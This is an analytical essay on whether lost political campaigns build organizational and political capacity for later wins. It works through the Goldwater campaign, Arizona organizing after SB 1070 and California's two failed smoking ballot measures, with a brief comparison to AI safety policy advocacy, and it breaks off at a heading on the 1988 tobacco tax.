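# Losing forward: whether failed campaigns build organizational and political capacity

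## The claim that lost campaigns build later wins

"Losing forward" is the claim that a campaign can fail in its stated aim and still leave its side better placed to win later. A campaign here means an organized, time-limited effort to get a particular law, ruling, vote or decision. Activists make the claim about lawsuits, elections, bills and ballot measures (proposals that voters decide directly), usually in reply to critics who think a risky early attempt wastes money and goodwill. The same dispute exists among AI safety advocates, who want governments to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They have already lost several campaigns, and they disagree about how much time remains for another try.

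A favorite American example is the 1964 presidential election. Barry Goldwater, an Arizona senator and the candidate of a young conservative movement inside the Republican Party, lost to Lyndon Johnson by 39 percent of the popular vote to 61 and carried only six states. The landslide also gave the Democrats more than thirty additional House seats, and Johnson used the larger majority to pass his Great Society programs, the most far-reaching liberal legislation since the New Deal. Yet in 1980 Ronald Reagan, who had made his political name with a televised speech for Goldwater, won the presidency as a conservative.

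### What Goldwater's campaign left behind

Mailing lists are the easiest legacy of a lost campaign to trace. *Empire of Direct Mail* (Moriyama, 2022), a history of conservative fundraising, reports that Richard Nixon's 1960 campaign drew about 40,000 individual donations. Four years later, 650,000 people gave to Goldwater, many a dollar or five dollars at a time, and fifteen million letters brought in $5.8 million. The party finished the election without a deficit and with a list of 221,000 contributors, which both the party and conservative groups later used.

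Richard Viguerie, a young fundraiser, made his own list of Goldwater donors. The clerk of the House kept public files on everyone who had given Goldwater $50 or more. The rules forbade photocopying, so Viguerie and several women he hired copied out 12,500 names and addresses by hand. He used those names to start a direct-mail company, as he recalled in American Experience's *Interview with Richard Viguerie, Conservative Activist, part 3 of 3*. By 1978 the company held the names of about fifteen million likely donors to conservative causes and grossed over $15 million a year. Nearly all of those names came from the fourteen years of work that followed the original list.

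The campaign also brought in four million volunteers, who handed out literature and contacted twelve million households. According to Judis (1985), in *Barry Goldwater's Curious Campaign*, the movement to draft Goldwater mattered more in the long run. Its organizer, Clifton White, brought together conservatives who kept control of the party's grassroots organization through the Nixon and Ford years. In West Tennessee, where the Republican Party hardly existed in 1960, he recruited Lamar Alexander and a group of activists, many still in their teens, who rebuilt the party there.

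Some conservatives planned for the defeat before the election. In October 1964 Robert Bauman, who chaired the student group Young Americans for Freedom, called a political consultant to propose an umbrella organization that would make use of the expected loss. The American Conservative Union held its founding meeting that December. It nearly ran out of money within weeks, and Moriyama quotes a 1965 report in which the group counted over 2,700 organizations competing for the same conservative donors. Lists from a lost campaign are less useful to each group when every group is writing to the same people. The network still survived. Schlozman and Rosenfeld (2019) describe a breakfast in May 1981 at which the Republican Party's chairman sat alone while Viguerie and the heads of other independent conservative groups avoided him.

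### Other causes of the later success

It is harder to tell how much the 1964 campaign contributed to the 1980 victory. Judis denies that one led directly to the other. Goldwater broke into the Deep South largely because of his vote against the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which he opposed on grounds of states' rights. He never attracted the Northern ethnic Democrats who later moved to the Republicans out of anger over taxes, crime, disorder and school busing, and he refused to campaign on the riots of summer 1964. A Macmillan history textbook adds that the failed war in Vietnam and court rulings on abortion and pornography undermined support for the Democrats' liberal agenda. It also covers the religious organizations that formed in the 1970s. Jerry Falwell, who led one of the largest, said he had thought Goldwater too liberal.

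Much of the movement's organization and fundraising also predated the campaign. The New York Review of Books notes that the magazine *National Review* and Young Americans for Freedom had helped Goldwater win the nomination. The Republican National Committee started its own direct-mail program in 1962, and by 1963 that program supplied 45 percent of the committee's money. Ray Bliss, who had opposed Goldwater's nomination, became chairman in 1965 and expanded the program until it supplied 82 percent of the committee's money in 1967. Reagan's 1966 campaign for governor of California relied on consultants who had worked for Goldwater's rival Nelson Rockefeller and were determined to avoid Goldwater's mistakes.

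Conservatives tend to tell the story with fewer causes. A commemorative article in The Daily Signal holds that there would have been no Reagan without Goldwater, because no other Republican nominee would have asked Reagan to give the speech. That may be right about the speech, but nobody can know whether Reagan would have found another way into politics. The numbers in such tributes also need checking. Heritage Foundation's *Barry Goldwater* credits him with broadening the party's financial base thirty to one, but the contributor counts it gives (40,000 to 50,000 in 1960, nearly 700,000 in 1964) show a ratio of about fifteen to one.

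### The worry about early failure

The argument against early attempts is that a failure can do more harm than wasting the effort put into it. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes how this can happen. Outsiders may hold one group's mistake against its whole field. A project takes staff and donations that might have done more good elsewhere. First public impressions can also stick. 80,000 Hours once promoted high-paid work as a way to fund charities, and people still think this is its main advice despite years of corrections. According to the guide, such damage is most likely in fields with no settled reputation, poor feedback and organized opponents, and AI policy may be the riskiest field it recommends.

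Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, applied this worry to two years of advocacy that included the campaign for SB 1047, the California AI safety bill vetoed that year. He argued that advocates had to describe vivid dangers to justify strict rules on systems that did not yet exist. When evidence then suggested that AI gave only limited help with making pathogens, the advocates who had relied on that danger lost credibility. The rules were also easy to oppose because their burdens would come immediately and their benefits later. In his view, the veto left a galvanized opposition whose members knew one another and had their arguments ready for the next bill. Leicht doubted that the campaigning had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely, and he would have preferred to put the effort into government institutes with technical staff. But he thought advocates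 should have pushed harder if the first opening was also the only one.

His essay relies on observation and was written within months of the events, and he concedes that he may overrate the opposition. But he clearly sets out the objections a defender of losing forward has to answer.

### What a defeat may leave

Defenders of losing campaigns argue that a campaign produces more than its result. Hightower (2019) gives one of the fullest statements of this argument in *Push, Push, Push*, a newspaper column. He says that good campaigns that lose attract new activists, develop skills, build organizations and networks, and encourage the next candidate. His example is Bernie Sanders, who lost four elections before winning the 1981 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont, by ten votes. The possible gains fall under four headings.

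- People: staff and volunteers who have run a campaign once and are willing to run another.
- Lists and relationships: the names of donors and supporters, and working ties with allies, officials and reporters.
- Expertise: knowledge of the subject, of the procedure, and of how the opponents fight.
- Precedents: a drafted bill, a legal argument or a recorded vote that a later effort can reuse.

Capacity can be organizational or political. Organizational capacity is what a group can use in its next effort: trained people, money, supporter lists, working relationships and know-how. Political capacity is the group's standing with decision-makers, including allies in office, credibility, a prepared bill and an issue already on the agenda. A defeat can raise one and lower the other. For example, a group may come out of a lost fight with twice the volunteers but no legislator willing to sponsor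 its next bill.

Precedents are the least obvious item, because a lost case can set a bad one. Jules Lobel, a lawyer who estimated that he had lost ten or fifteen cases, wrote a book about how lost cases can also help later campaigns, and summarized it in a Democracy Now! interview, *Success Without Victory* (2003). His earliest example is Salmon Chase, who defended people escaping slavery and repeatedly lost in court. The new Republican Party later built its platform on the arguments in his briefs. Lobel's examples show that later campaigners can reuse a losing argument, but not how much the argument contributed to what came after.

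Organizers across the political spectrum claim that lost campaigns build later wins. The day before right-wing paramilitaries murdered her, Rosa Luxemburg wrote that final victory would rest on every earlier failure, as Commonweal recounts. American Majority, which trains candidates, tells those who lose to keep their contacts for the next race. After Sanders lost the Democratic nomination in 2016, an article in Common Dreams pointed to the trained organizers and the lists of volunteers and donors that his campaign left behind. One of his early backers cited the losing campaigns of Goldwater and Jesse Jackson as reasons for optimism.

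The Commons Library's *How Healthy Campaigns Respond in the Face of Bad News*, training material from the climate group 350.org, describes Indigenous campaigners who failed to stop the Keystone I oil pipeline in North America. They took their experience to about a dozen tribes in the path of its successor, Keystone XL, and by one organizer's account, funders who had said that pipeline fights never win finally gave money. The example is specific and covers relationships, expertise and money, but organizers tell it to encourage other organizers. None of these statements tests the claim, and "losing forward" is a convenient name for it rather than an established theory.

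### Three comparisons

Disputes over lost campaigns often go wrong because the two sides are comparing the loss with different things.

A loss can be compared with no campaign at all, by asking whether the side would be weaker today if its money and volunteers had gone to other work. For 1964 this means imagining a moderate Republican nominee, with *National Review*, the student group and the party's direct-mail program still in place. There would still have been anger over Vietnam and crime, but Viguerie would not have had his 12,500 names.

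A loss can also be compared with a win, which is nearly always better. Critics who list what a defeated campaign failed to get are usually making this comparison. It does not help a group decide whether to run a campaign, because the group cannot choose the result.

A loss now can also be compared with a better-prepared attempt later, as Leicht does. Campaigning and losing may leave a movement stronger than not campaigning would have, but still be a poor choice if two years of preparation would have produced a win or a less damaging loss. Whether waiting is better depends on whether a later chance will come and what happens in the meantime.

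Only comparisons with running no campaign and with running one later help decide whether to run a campaign now. Both also require some estimate of the chance of winning outright, and of the gains and losses if the campaign fails.

### Counterfactuals and survivorship bias

Both useful comparisons depend on what would have happened if nobody had run the campaign, or if its resources had gone elsewhere. An invented example shows how easy this is to overlook. Suppose eighty towns each have a group that wants to ban gasoline leaf blowers. In forty towns the group forces a vote and loses, and in the other forty it never tries. Ten years later, ten of the forty towns where the group lost have a ban.

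Suppose campaigns for a ban lose in forty places, and ten of those places later pass one. A writer who wants to know how bans come about visits only those ten. In each, she hears that the early defeat trained the volunteers and built the list of supporters, and every detail may be true. But judging defeats only by these cases is survivorship bias, because it leaves out the forgotten defeats that were never followed by a win. The success rate is 100 percent in the places she visited, but 25 percent across all forty.

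Estimating the effect of the defeats requires comparing that figure with the rate in the forty towns that never held a vote. If ten of those towns also have a ban by now, the rate is 25 percent in both groups and the defeats added nothing. If only four do, the defeats may have added six bans, and if sixteen do, they may have prevented six. The writer's ten interviews would be the same in all three cases.

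Even the full count can mislead, because groups that force a vote may have been larger and richer from the start, in which case they would have done better later even without the defeat. Real records also contain little about cases like the thirty towns where nothing followed. Eschle (2018), writing on the Occupy protest camp in Glasgow, remarks that scholars of social movements have only recently begun to study why movements end.

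Different kinds of evidence address different parts of this problem. Case histories can show whether a particular person, list or legal argument passed from a lost campaign to a later one, but not whether the later campaign would have won anyway. Comparisons that include campaigns that never recovered address survivorship bias but do not account for the groups' unequal starting strength. Natural experiments, in which chance or an outside rule decides who takes part, come closest to a true counterfactual, but they usually measure individuals' later behavior rather than whether laws pass. Surveys and experiments with activists can show whether people stay, quit or change tactics after a loss, so they are mainly evidence about the first of the four gains. The record of AI safety campaigns is the most direct evidence for the AI case but also the shortest, since the California veto dates only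 from 2024.

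## How a lost campaign could add to capacity

Most research on how political groups gain strength comes from scholars of community organizing, who study why some groups achieve more than others with similar or greater resources. Few of them set out to study defeat, but their findings suggest what a group could gain from a lost campaign and why many groups gain very little.

### Strategic capacity

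Marshall Ganz worked for the United Farm Workers, the union that organized California's grape pickers, before he became a scholar. In *Why David Sometimes Wins*, Ganz (2009) asks why that union succeeded when two richer rivals failed to organize the same workers. The rivals were the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the Teamsters, then the country's largest union. The farm workers' own association was small and short of money, but in April 1966 it won the first real union contract in California farm labor. By 1977 the union had more than 100 contracts and 50,000 dues-paying members.

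Ganz's explanation is "strategic capacity", the ability to devise good strategy. It depends on how motivated the leaders are, how much they know about the people and places involved, and whether they learn from what they try. Leaders with varied backgrounds and contacts tend to have more of it, as do groups that argue openly about strategy and answer to their own members. Organizers often cannot get the information they need until they act and see how others respond. A losing campaign could supply this information as well as a winning one.

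The history of the farm workers gives only limited support to that idea. Organizers tried to build a union in the California fields in three periods between 1901 and 1951, and failed each time. The AFL took part in all three attempts. If defeat alone taught strategy, the AFL should have been well prepared by the 1960s, but a new group beat it. Ganz argues that officials who were appointed from above and funded from outside the fields had less reason to learn, because they could repeat their mistakes as long as the money kept coming.

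He compared the choices the three organizations made at the same moments between 1959 and 1967, so a change in the political climate cannot explain why one did better than the others. But he says he did not test the effect of any single factor, and he had worked for the winning side. He also warns that groups can lose strategic capacity when their leaders become too alike, stop tolerating dissent or stop answering to members. The union itself declined in the 1980s and 1990s.

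### Organizing and mobilizing

The political scientist Hahrie Han studied local chapters of two national associations, one for health and one for the environment. She chose pairs of chapters that worked on the same issue in similar communities, but one chapter in each pair involved many more people. In an interview with Good Authority, a political science site, she explained the difference as one between mobilizing and organizing. Mobilizers call on people who are already willing to act, while organizers also develop people's skills and motivation so that they go on to recruit and lead others.

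In Scholars Strategy Network's podcast interview *Organizing for Leadership* (2021), Han described two environmental groups that wanted supporters to send letters to newspapers. One supplied a template, so supporters only had to enter a name, pick a local paper and click. The other put each volunteer in touch with someone nearby, and the two wrote a letter together. The template produced letters faster, but Han argues that people stay active mainly out of commitment to one another, and the second group's volunteers had at least met each other.

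The difference matters when a campaign loses. A group that only mobilizes asks for small, easy actions, and after the vote it has nothing left to ask for. The staff who wrote the emails leave when the money stops. The group is left with a list of people who once clicked on something, most of whom have never met and none of whom has run anything. Such a list can still be valuable, as Viguerie's was, but he had to build a company to use it. A campaign that also organizes may leave volunteers who know each other, have already led meetings, and can start again without waiting for a paid organizer.

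A campaign can also turn people into supporters. Han cites the sociologist Ziad Munson, who interviewed front-line anti-abortion activists and found that about 47 percent had favored abortion rights or held no view when they joined. Many had come to make friends in a new town. So after a defeat, a movement's members may include people who would not have been on any list of sympathizers at the start.

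Han found that chapters that only organized had committed members but few of them, and that the most successful chapters mobilized to find people and organized to keep them. Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign did both on a large scale, with 2.2 million volunteers in 10,000 neighborhood teams, each responsible for real results. When one volunteer thought of quitting because her husband had cancer, her team moved its work to her house.

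Han's evidence is about how many people take part, and she did not follow the chapters through defeats. She also ran field experiments in which groups treated people more as friends would, for instance by responding to their goals and referring to a shared past. This made people more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings, but the experiments do not show that the increase would last after a lost campaign.

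### Arizona after 2010

Han, McKenna and Oyakawa (2021) studied six organizations in *Prisms of the People* to learn how groups turn participation into political power. They compare an organization to a prism because its internal design determines how much influence it produces from the people and money that go in. Membership numbers alone are a poor guide to that influence. At a Harvard book talk, published as the Ash Center's *Power and Organizing in Twenty-First Century America* (2021), Elizabeth McKenna cited earlier research on Congress in which the side with more members won only about half the time. Members of the six organizations were committed but flexible and did not depend on outside patrons, and many could plan strategy themselves. Their leaders cared less about winning any one vote than about how many options they would have afterward.

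Arizona comes closest to a case of losing forward. On April 23, 2010, Governor Jan Brewer signed SB 1070, which made it a state crime to be in Arizona without immigration papers and required police to check the status of people they stopped and suspected of being in the country illegally. Opponents kept up a vigil at the state capitol for more than 100 days but did not stop the law. The federal government had more success in court, winning a preliminary injunction against key provisions, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Arizona*. In June 2012 the Supreme Court struck down three of the four provisions before it, as Common Dreams (2012) reported.

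Several groups grew out of the fight. The people at the vigil founded Promise Arizona, which trained young Latinos to register voters and lead teams. Alejandra Gomez and Tomás Robles, who met through the protests, later built Living United for Change in Arizona (LUCHA). Truthout's *Barrio Defense* describes how neighborhoods formed Barrio Defense Committees, whose members promised to help each other if the authorities deported someone.

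They soon had victories. Margaret Post reports in a 2013 case study for the Center for Community Change that Promise Arizona helped defeat another package of immigration restrictions in 2011. That year voters also recalled Russell Pearce, the state senate president and architect of SB 1070. Promise Arizona's political arm worked on the recall, although PBS's *Activist's new book on SB1070 backlash* names another activist, Randy Parraz, as the recall's leader.

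In 2012 the movement tried to defeat Joe Arpaio, the Maricopa County sheriff, whose deputies had carried out immigration sweeps since the mid-2000s. Promise Arizona and a hospitality workers' union recruited 3,264 active volunteers, who worked nearly 15,000 shifts and registered 34,327 voters. Arpaio still won by 7 percent, but he lost four years later. In that election voters also approved a LUCHA-backed measure for paid sick leave and a minimum wage of $12 by 2020.

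McKenna credits the way organizers built the 2012 campaign for some of their strength in 2016. In 2012 they had moved many supporters onto the permanent early-voting list and learned how much depended on the county recorder, whose office printed the wrong election date on Spanish-language material that year and still had about 460,000 ballots to count after election day. In 2016 the organizers paid attention to that office too, and the recorder lost her seat. McKenna also shows that LUCHA's group of volunteer leaders grew steadily, while an organization built around elections gained volunteers in even years and lost them in odd ones.

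Other things changed between 2012 and 2016. A federal judge found that Arpaio's deputies had policed Latinos unconstitutionally, and shortly before the election news broke that Arpaio would face prosecution for contempt of court, according to Capital & Main's *Election Inflections*. The Latino electorate was young and growing. Sterling and Joffe-Block, in *How activists fought Joe Arpaio's immigration roundups*, write that the movement "contributed to" his defeat, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

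It is even harder to say what the failure to stop SB 1070 contributed. Gomez had been organizing against Arpaio since 2007. Another group, the Repeal Coalition, passed from student volunteers to immigrant leaders just before the law was enacted, according to La Prensa's *Arizona Immigrants Create New Model of Organizing*. The law also frightened people into organizing, and it might have done so even if nobody had campaigned against the bill. A group that fails to pass its own bill gets no such push, because nothing changes for the people it hopes to recruit. The 2012 sheriff's race is the better example of losing forward, since organizers ran one campaign, lost it, and reused identifiable parts of it.

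Han and her colleagues deliberately chose successful groups from states with different politics, so survivorship bias limits what their cases can show. Post's study came from a partner organization of Promise Arizona. The wins did not settle the matter either. In 2024 voters approved Proposition 314, a ballot measure on immigration enforcement. LUCHA had campaigned against it, and its leaders feared it would bring back the days of SB 1070, La Voz/The Republic reported.

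### A simple model

A short formula helps to separate the considerations:

Value of a loss = s × V × (g − h) − K

- V is the value of a later win.
- g is the rise in the chance of that win from capacity gained in the lost campaign.
- h is the fall in the same chance from lost credibility and counter-mobilization, meaning the money, organization and skill that opponents gain because of the campaign.
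- s is the chance that a second attempt comes in time to matter.
- K is the cost of the campaign.

As an invented example, suppose a later win is worth 100, the campaign uses resources worth 5 in the same units, and the loss raises the chance of a later win by 10 percentage points on balance, so that g − h = 0.10. If the chance of a timely second attempt, s, is 0.9, the loss is worth 0.9 × 100 × 0.10 − 5 = +4. If s is 0.4, it is worth −1, even though the gain in capacity is the same. With these numbers, the loss has a positive net value only if s is above 0.5.

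The result is just as sensitive to the opposition. Suppose the 10 points are a gain of 15 minus a harm of 5. If opponents organize better than expected and the harm rises to 12, only 3 points remain, and the lost campaign is worth −2.3 even with s = 0.9. Estimates of g and h should cover the whole movement, including volunteers who take their skills to another group and allies who had no part in the campaign.

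These figures assume that the campaign has already lost. A group deciding whether to start one must also count the chance of winning. Suppose that in the unfavorable case above, where s = 0.4 and the loss is worth −1, the campaign has a 5 percent chance of an immediate win, also worth 100. Its expected value is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 4 − 5, or +3.8. Even a small chance of winning can justify a campaign whose loss would leave the group worse off. The argument about losing forward therefore matters most when a campaign has almost no chance of winning, which is also when people most often make it.

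Even if a lost campaign has a positive value, the group might have gained more by spending the same money on training or research. Let r be the rise in the chance of a later win from that spending. If the cost and the chance of a second attempt are the same either way, the lost campaign was the better use of money only if g − h is greater than r. With s = 0.9, training that raises the chance of a later win by 6 points is worth 0.4, which is less than the +4 from the lost campaign. Training that raises it by 12 points is worth 5.8, which is more.

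A campaign might build more capacity than training would, or less. Ganz's point about learning through action favors campaigning, since a training course cannot show how a particular opponent will fight or which legislators will break a promise. Deadlines and real responsibility may also teach volunteers faster. But training does not provoke an opposition, and it lets a group save its first public attempt for later. Nearly 1,200 people in Arizona went through movement training after 2009, some of it before Promise Arizona existed, so not all of the skill there came from campaigns, though the campaigns gave trainees a reason to use it.

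### The conditions for a useful loss

For g to be above zero, someone has to be left to use what the campaign produced. The American Conservative Union almost failed to meet this condition. If a group closes, its volunteers may carry on elsewhere, but its data and working relationships are easily lost. A group is more likely to survive if it has funding that does not depend on winning.

The group must also be able to tell why it lost. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review by political scientist Steven Teles and former foundation official Mark Schmitt, explains why this is hard. It compares two American campaigns with similar strategies and very large resources. Health care reform passed in 2010 after decades of work and a well-known failure in the early 1990s. The campaign to limit carbon emissions through tradable permits lasted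 more than a decade, but its bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mostly luck. If they are right, the losers could study their defeat closely and still draw the wrong lesson. Arizona's organizers had an easier task in 2012, because a wrongly printed date and a backlog of ballots are specific problems that belong to one office.

The rules and the calendar both affect s. Arizona elects its sheriffs every four years, so Arpaio's opponents knew when their next chance would come. The sponsor of a defeated bill has no guarantee that the legislature will return to the subject. Even when another attempt is possible, it may come too late, as it could in AI policy if dangerous systems arrive within a few years. The farm workers' breakthrough came fifteen years after the end of the last failed wave of organizing and more than sixty after the start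 of the first. A movement with less time could not count such a late win as a benefit of its early defeats.

Finally, the losing side has to gain more from the campaign than its opponents do. Teles and Schmitt warn that even small early successes can rouse an opposition and make later change harder. Opponents also learn. Public interest lawsuits worked well in the 1970s until their targets built their own organizations and found ways to resist. A campaign that reveals its best arguments and tactics and then loses has given its opponents practice in countering them.

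Because s and g − h are multiplied, a high value of one cannot make up for a near-zero value of the other. A group gets little use from thousands of new volunteers if nobody will get to vote again, or from a second vote if it has dissolved.

### Measuring capacity

The easiest things to count after a campaign are often the least informative. In *A shield not a sword*, an interview published by the consultancy Firetail, Teles calls report downloads, page views and retweets "vanity metrics". Email lists have a similar problem. Promise Arizona had 10,704 addresses on its list after the 2012 election, but 2,167 active volunteers had worked on its share of the sheriff's race. A better measure of the capacity that campaign added would be how many of the 2,167 worked on the next campaign, and how many of those led a team.

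Teles and Schmitt advise foundations to evaluate advocates rather than single campaigns. An evaluator should ask whether an organization finds talented people, understands its opponents and changes its tactics when they stop working, and which groups others in the field consult and trust. Some gains will appear outside the organization. If a small group trains young staff who then move to more prominent ones, high turnover may be a sign of success. This takes judgment, and Teles and Schmitt compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst who has to weigh unreliable sources.

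Researchers can measure some parts of political capacity more directly. Han and her colleagues asked members of Virginia's House of Delegates which organizations they planned strategy with. New Virginia Majority, a voting rights group with four or five full-time staff, ranked fifth in influence, behind much larger organizations such as Planned Parenthood. In Cincinnati, they mapped the working relationships among local leaders in 2013 and 2016, and found that a faith-based group called the Amos Project had moved from the edge of the network toward its center. The Cincinnati study is more useful here because it measured influence at two dates, and a group that is influential after a campaign may have been influential before it.

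They also tried to measure influence after a defeat. In 2018 the group Faith in Minnesota backed Erin Murphy for governor, and she lost the Democratic primary. The researchers counted how often candidates on Twitter used some of the group's favorite words, such as "dignity" and "abundance", and could still detect the group's influence in the general election. However, a candidate can adopt a word without giving anything up.

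Teles and Schmitt acknowledge a weakness in relying on judgment, which is that the people who know most about a campaign have strong reasons to exaggerate its importance. Their advice to use the longest practical time horizon makes such exaggeration harder to correct. They cite the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed guarantee of sex equality in the US Constitution, as a failure that left momentum for change through the courts. The campaign may have had that effect, but they offer no way to tell what judges would have done without it.

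Claims of losing forward have the same problem when people first make them after the defeat. Every campaign leaves something behind, and its defenders can choose whichever number went up. No result would count against the claim, because they can credit the loss for a later win or say the movement is still building if no win follows.

A group can avoid this by writing down its expectations before the vote. An evaluator who replied to Teles and Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review recommends that advocates state their assumptions about how change will happen, then check which were wrong. *Assessing Advocacy*, published in the same journal, describes a way to rate a project on nine conditions, including its timing and the quality of its champions, before funders commit money.

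For a campaign that may lose, such a statement could be short. A group with 300 volunteers might predict that, after a defeat, 100 will work on another campaign within eighteen months, ten will lead teams, and two legislators will sponsor the next bill. The group should also predict how much its opponents will grow. If only 20 volunteers return and the opposition has doubled its budget, the group will know that the loss did not build the capacity it had hoped for.

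## Case history: smoking restrictions in California after two lost ballot measures

In 1978 and 1980 Californians voted down two statewide measures to restrict smoking, each with about 46 percent in favor. By October 1988 the state had 158 local laws on smoking at work, and the next month voters approved a tobacco tax that paid for the largest anti-smoking program in the world. The same few people ran both losing campaigns and then led the push for local laws, so this case shows more clearly than Arizona's what carried over from a defeat to later efforts.

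The fullest account is *Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach 2000). Stanton Glantz, a statistician and heart researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, was the first campaign's technical expert and later president of the group that grew out of it, so he had reason to believe that the defeats had been worthwhile. But the book also uses confidential tobacco company papers, many of them released because of a Minnesota lawsuit, which show how the winning side saw the same events.

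### Two defeats

In the 1970s the big health charities treated smoking mainly as a matter between doctors and patients. The idea that nonsmokers had a right to clean indoor air came from small volunteer groups, most of them called Group Against Smoking Pollution, or GASP. Two lawyers, Paul Loveday and Peter Hanauer, led the Berkeley group. They persuaded the city council, which voted 9–0 in April 1977 to restrict smoking in indoor public places and require nonsmoking sections in restaurants.

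The campaigners had always wanted a state law and saw Berkeley as practice for it. When their bill died in a state legislative committee, they took the question to the voters. Volunteers collected most of the 300,000 signatures needed, and the whole drive cost only $50,000. The measure went on the November 1978 ballot as Proposition 5. It banned smoking in enclosed public places and workplaces, with exceptions, and set a $50 fine. Early polls, including the tobacco industry's own, found three-to-one support for protecting nonsmokers.

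The exemptions helped the opposition. Loveday and Hanauer had exempted pool halls and professional wrestling and bowling matches. They had also exempted rock concerts, reasoning that nobody enforced the drug laws there either. The industry's radio advertisements made fun of the list. Its strategists also kept all mention of health out of the campaign because they expected to lose on that question.

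The tobacco industry's main argument against the measure was cost. In December 1977 its pollster, Lance Tarrance, had asked voters how they would vote if the measure cost taxpayers various amounts. Support was 71 percent at $500,000, 54 percent at $5 million and 41 percent at $20 million. The industry then hired consultants, who estimated the cost at $43 million. Almost $20 million was for "No Smoking" signs, and that figure came from an arithmetic error. The consultants needed the square root of the floor area of state buildings. The area was about 207 million square feet, so the root was about 14,400 feet, but they wrote 14.4 million. With the error corrected, the signs would have cost $19,700. Someone leaked the consultants' reports to the campaign for the measure, but few journalists could follow the explanation of the error, and the industry quickly ran an advertisement ridiculing the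 lower figure.

The tobacco industry spent $6.4 million, and the measure's supporters spent $633,465. The measure lost by 54.4 percent to 45.6, according to the official record, *Regulation of Smoking* (1978).

Loveday and Hanauer tried again almost at once, encouraged by a consulting firm that had just won a famous property tax cut and offered to raise the money by mail. Their new measure, Proposition 10, corrected the faults that had hurt the earlier one. It treated all concerts alike, dropped a requirement for partitions between smokers and nonsmokers, and limited government spending on signs. *Smoking and No-Smoking Sections* (1980), the official record, gives the fine as $15 and notes that nobody could be arrested for a violation.

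The consultants left two months into the signature drive because donors gave too little. Volunteers rescued the petition, partly by collecting signatures from people in line outside cinemas showing *The Empire Strikes Back*. Early support was 72 percent, four points higher than for Proposition 5 at the same stage. This time the industry spent $2.7 million against the supporters' $707,678, and the measure lost 53.4 percent to 46.6.

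The organizers had learned from the first defeat how to draft a better measure, but they still could not pass it. Their share of the vote rose by one percentage point, even though their opponents had a much smaller budget than before. Glantz and Balbach think the organizers lacked the money to answer the industry's advertising across so large a state.

### From the ballot to city councils

In December 1980, a month after the second loss, Hanauer, Loveday and Glantz met in Hanauer's living room with Ray Weisberg, a doctor, and Chuck Mawson, a campaign volunteer. They decided to stop seeking a state law and work on one city at a time. They reasoned that lobbyists and television advertising would have less influence on council members who knew the residents asking for the law. This was strategic adaptation, a deliberate change of target, argument or method in response to a defeat.

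All four possible gains from a lost campaign appear in what the organizers did next. They raised money from the mailing list built during both campaigns. Mawson quit his job as a computer salesman to work full time, and the campaign's part-time bookkeeper stayed on. Weisberg, who had brought the American Cancer Society into the Proposition 5 campaign, promised to ask it for seed money. They renamed the organization Californians for Nonsmokers' Rights. In July 1981 the small town of Ukiah, 150 miles north of San Francisco, passed the first ordinance of the new effort, and its text was almost identical to that of Proposition 10.

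By May 1983, twenty-one cities and counties had such laws. San Francisco became the twenty-second in June, with an ordinance that required employers to accommodate nonsmokers or make the work area smoke-free. The industry paid a firm to collect signatures for a referendum, and the ordinance went to the voters that November as Proposition P.

In San Francisco, the veterans used what they had learned about fighting the tobacco industry. They had spent much of their effort in 1978 disputing the industry's claims, but in 1983 they made the industry itself the issue, with the slogan that it should "butt out" of San Francisco. Loveday and other volunteer lawyers pressed broadcasters to say who was really paying for the opposing advertisements, and the NBC stations agreed. The consultants who ran the industry's campaign had also worked against Proposition 10. They wrote in their report on the loss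 that the other side had focused clearly on health in the final days, unlike in the earlier campaigns.

Proposition P passed by only 1,259 votes, so the lessons of the two defeats may well have decided it, but several other factors may have too. The mayor and ten of the eleven supervisors backed the ordinance. Supporters had to reach 380,000 registered voters instead of 11 million, and Hanauer thought their $125,000 went further in one city than half a million dollars had statewide.

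### Were the defeats needed?

GASP had already won a local ordinance in Berkeley in 1977, by a unanimous vote and with a small volunteer group, which makes it harder to credit the two losses with the local strategy. When the organizers met in 1980, they chose the local route because Berkeley was their one clear success. They could have gone to other city councils right after the Berkeley vote. On that view, the ballot campaigns delayed them by almost four years and used up about $1.3 million, more than ten times what it later cost to win in San Francisco.

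One reply is that the organizers drew the wrong lesson from Berkeley. They took it as a sign that they were ready for a state law, and they tried for one again even after a failed bill and a failed ballot measure. Perhaps only a second defeat could change their minds. If so, its main benefit was to end a mistake that a group with better judgment would have ended without it. That is a weaker claim than saying the defeat built new capacity.

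The other reply is stronger. In 1977 GASP had experience in one city but few ways to reach sympathizers elsewhere. Two statewide petition drives found donors and volunteers across California, and the Proposition 5 campaign recruited both Weisberg and Glantz. A mailing list is one way to find the local people that a local strategy needs. Counting how many early ordinances began with someone on that list would do much to settle the question.

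The national pattern is consistent with this. At the end of 1986, 192 cities and counties in the United States had strong laws on smoking at work, and 112 of them were in California, which had about a tenth of the population. An organization working full time on local laws was probably part of the reason California had so many, but it might have formed without the two defeats. The 80 places outside California had also passed strong laws, although by 1984 the Californians were helping some campaigns in other states.

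Critics of early campaigns also worry that a defeat discredits the idea. The best evidence on this comes from the tobacco industry, which had no reason to understate the harm to its opponents. In a private analysis in February 1980, Tarrance's firm warned its clients that beating Proposition 5 "did not lessen the public's desire for smoking regulation" and had only persuaded people that this was a bad law. Surveys after the 1978 vote had found that 71 percent would support some regulation of smoking in public places. The firm was right about public opinion, but Proposition 10 still lost. Its early support was higher than Proposition 5's and fell in the same way.

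The industry's campaign may even have helped its opponents. Glantz and Balbach describe it as the largest public awareness campaign on secondhand smoke the world had seen, because the advertisements had to concede that other people's smoke was a nuisance before attacking the measure. This is plausible but overstated, because the advertisements deliberately avoided health and so could have taught voters that the issue existed but little about the danger. Tarrance did find that 59 percent of those polled in 1983 thought secondhand smoke harmful, up from 49 percent in 1978. But the 1983 campaign was in San Francisco while the earlier one covered the whole state, and belief in the danger had been rising sharply before anyone voted on Proposition 5.

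### The tobacco tax of 1988

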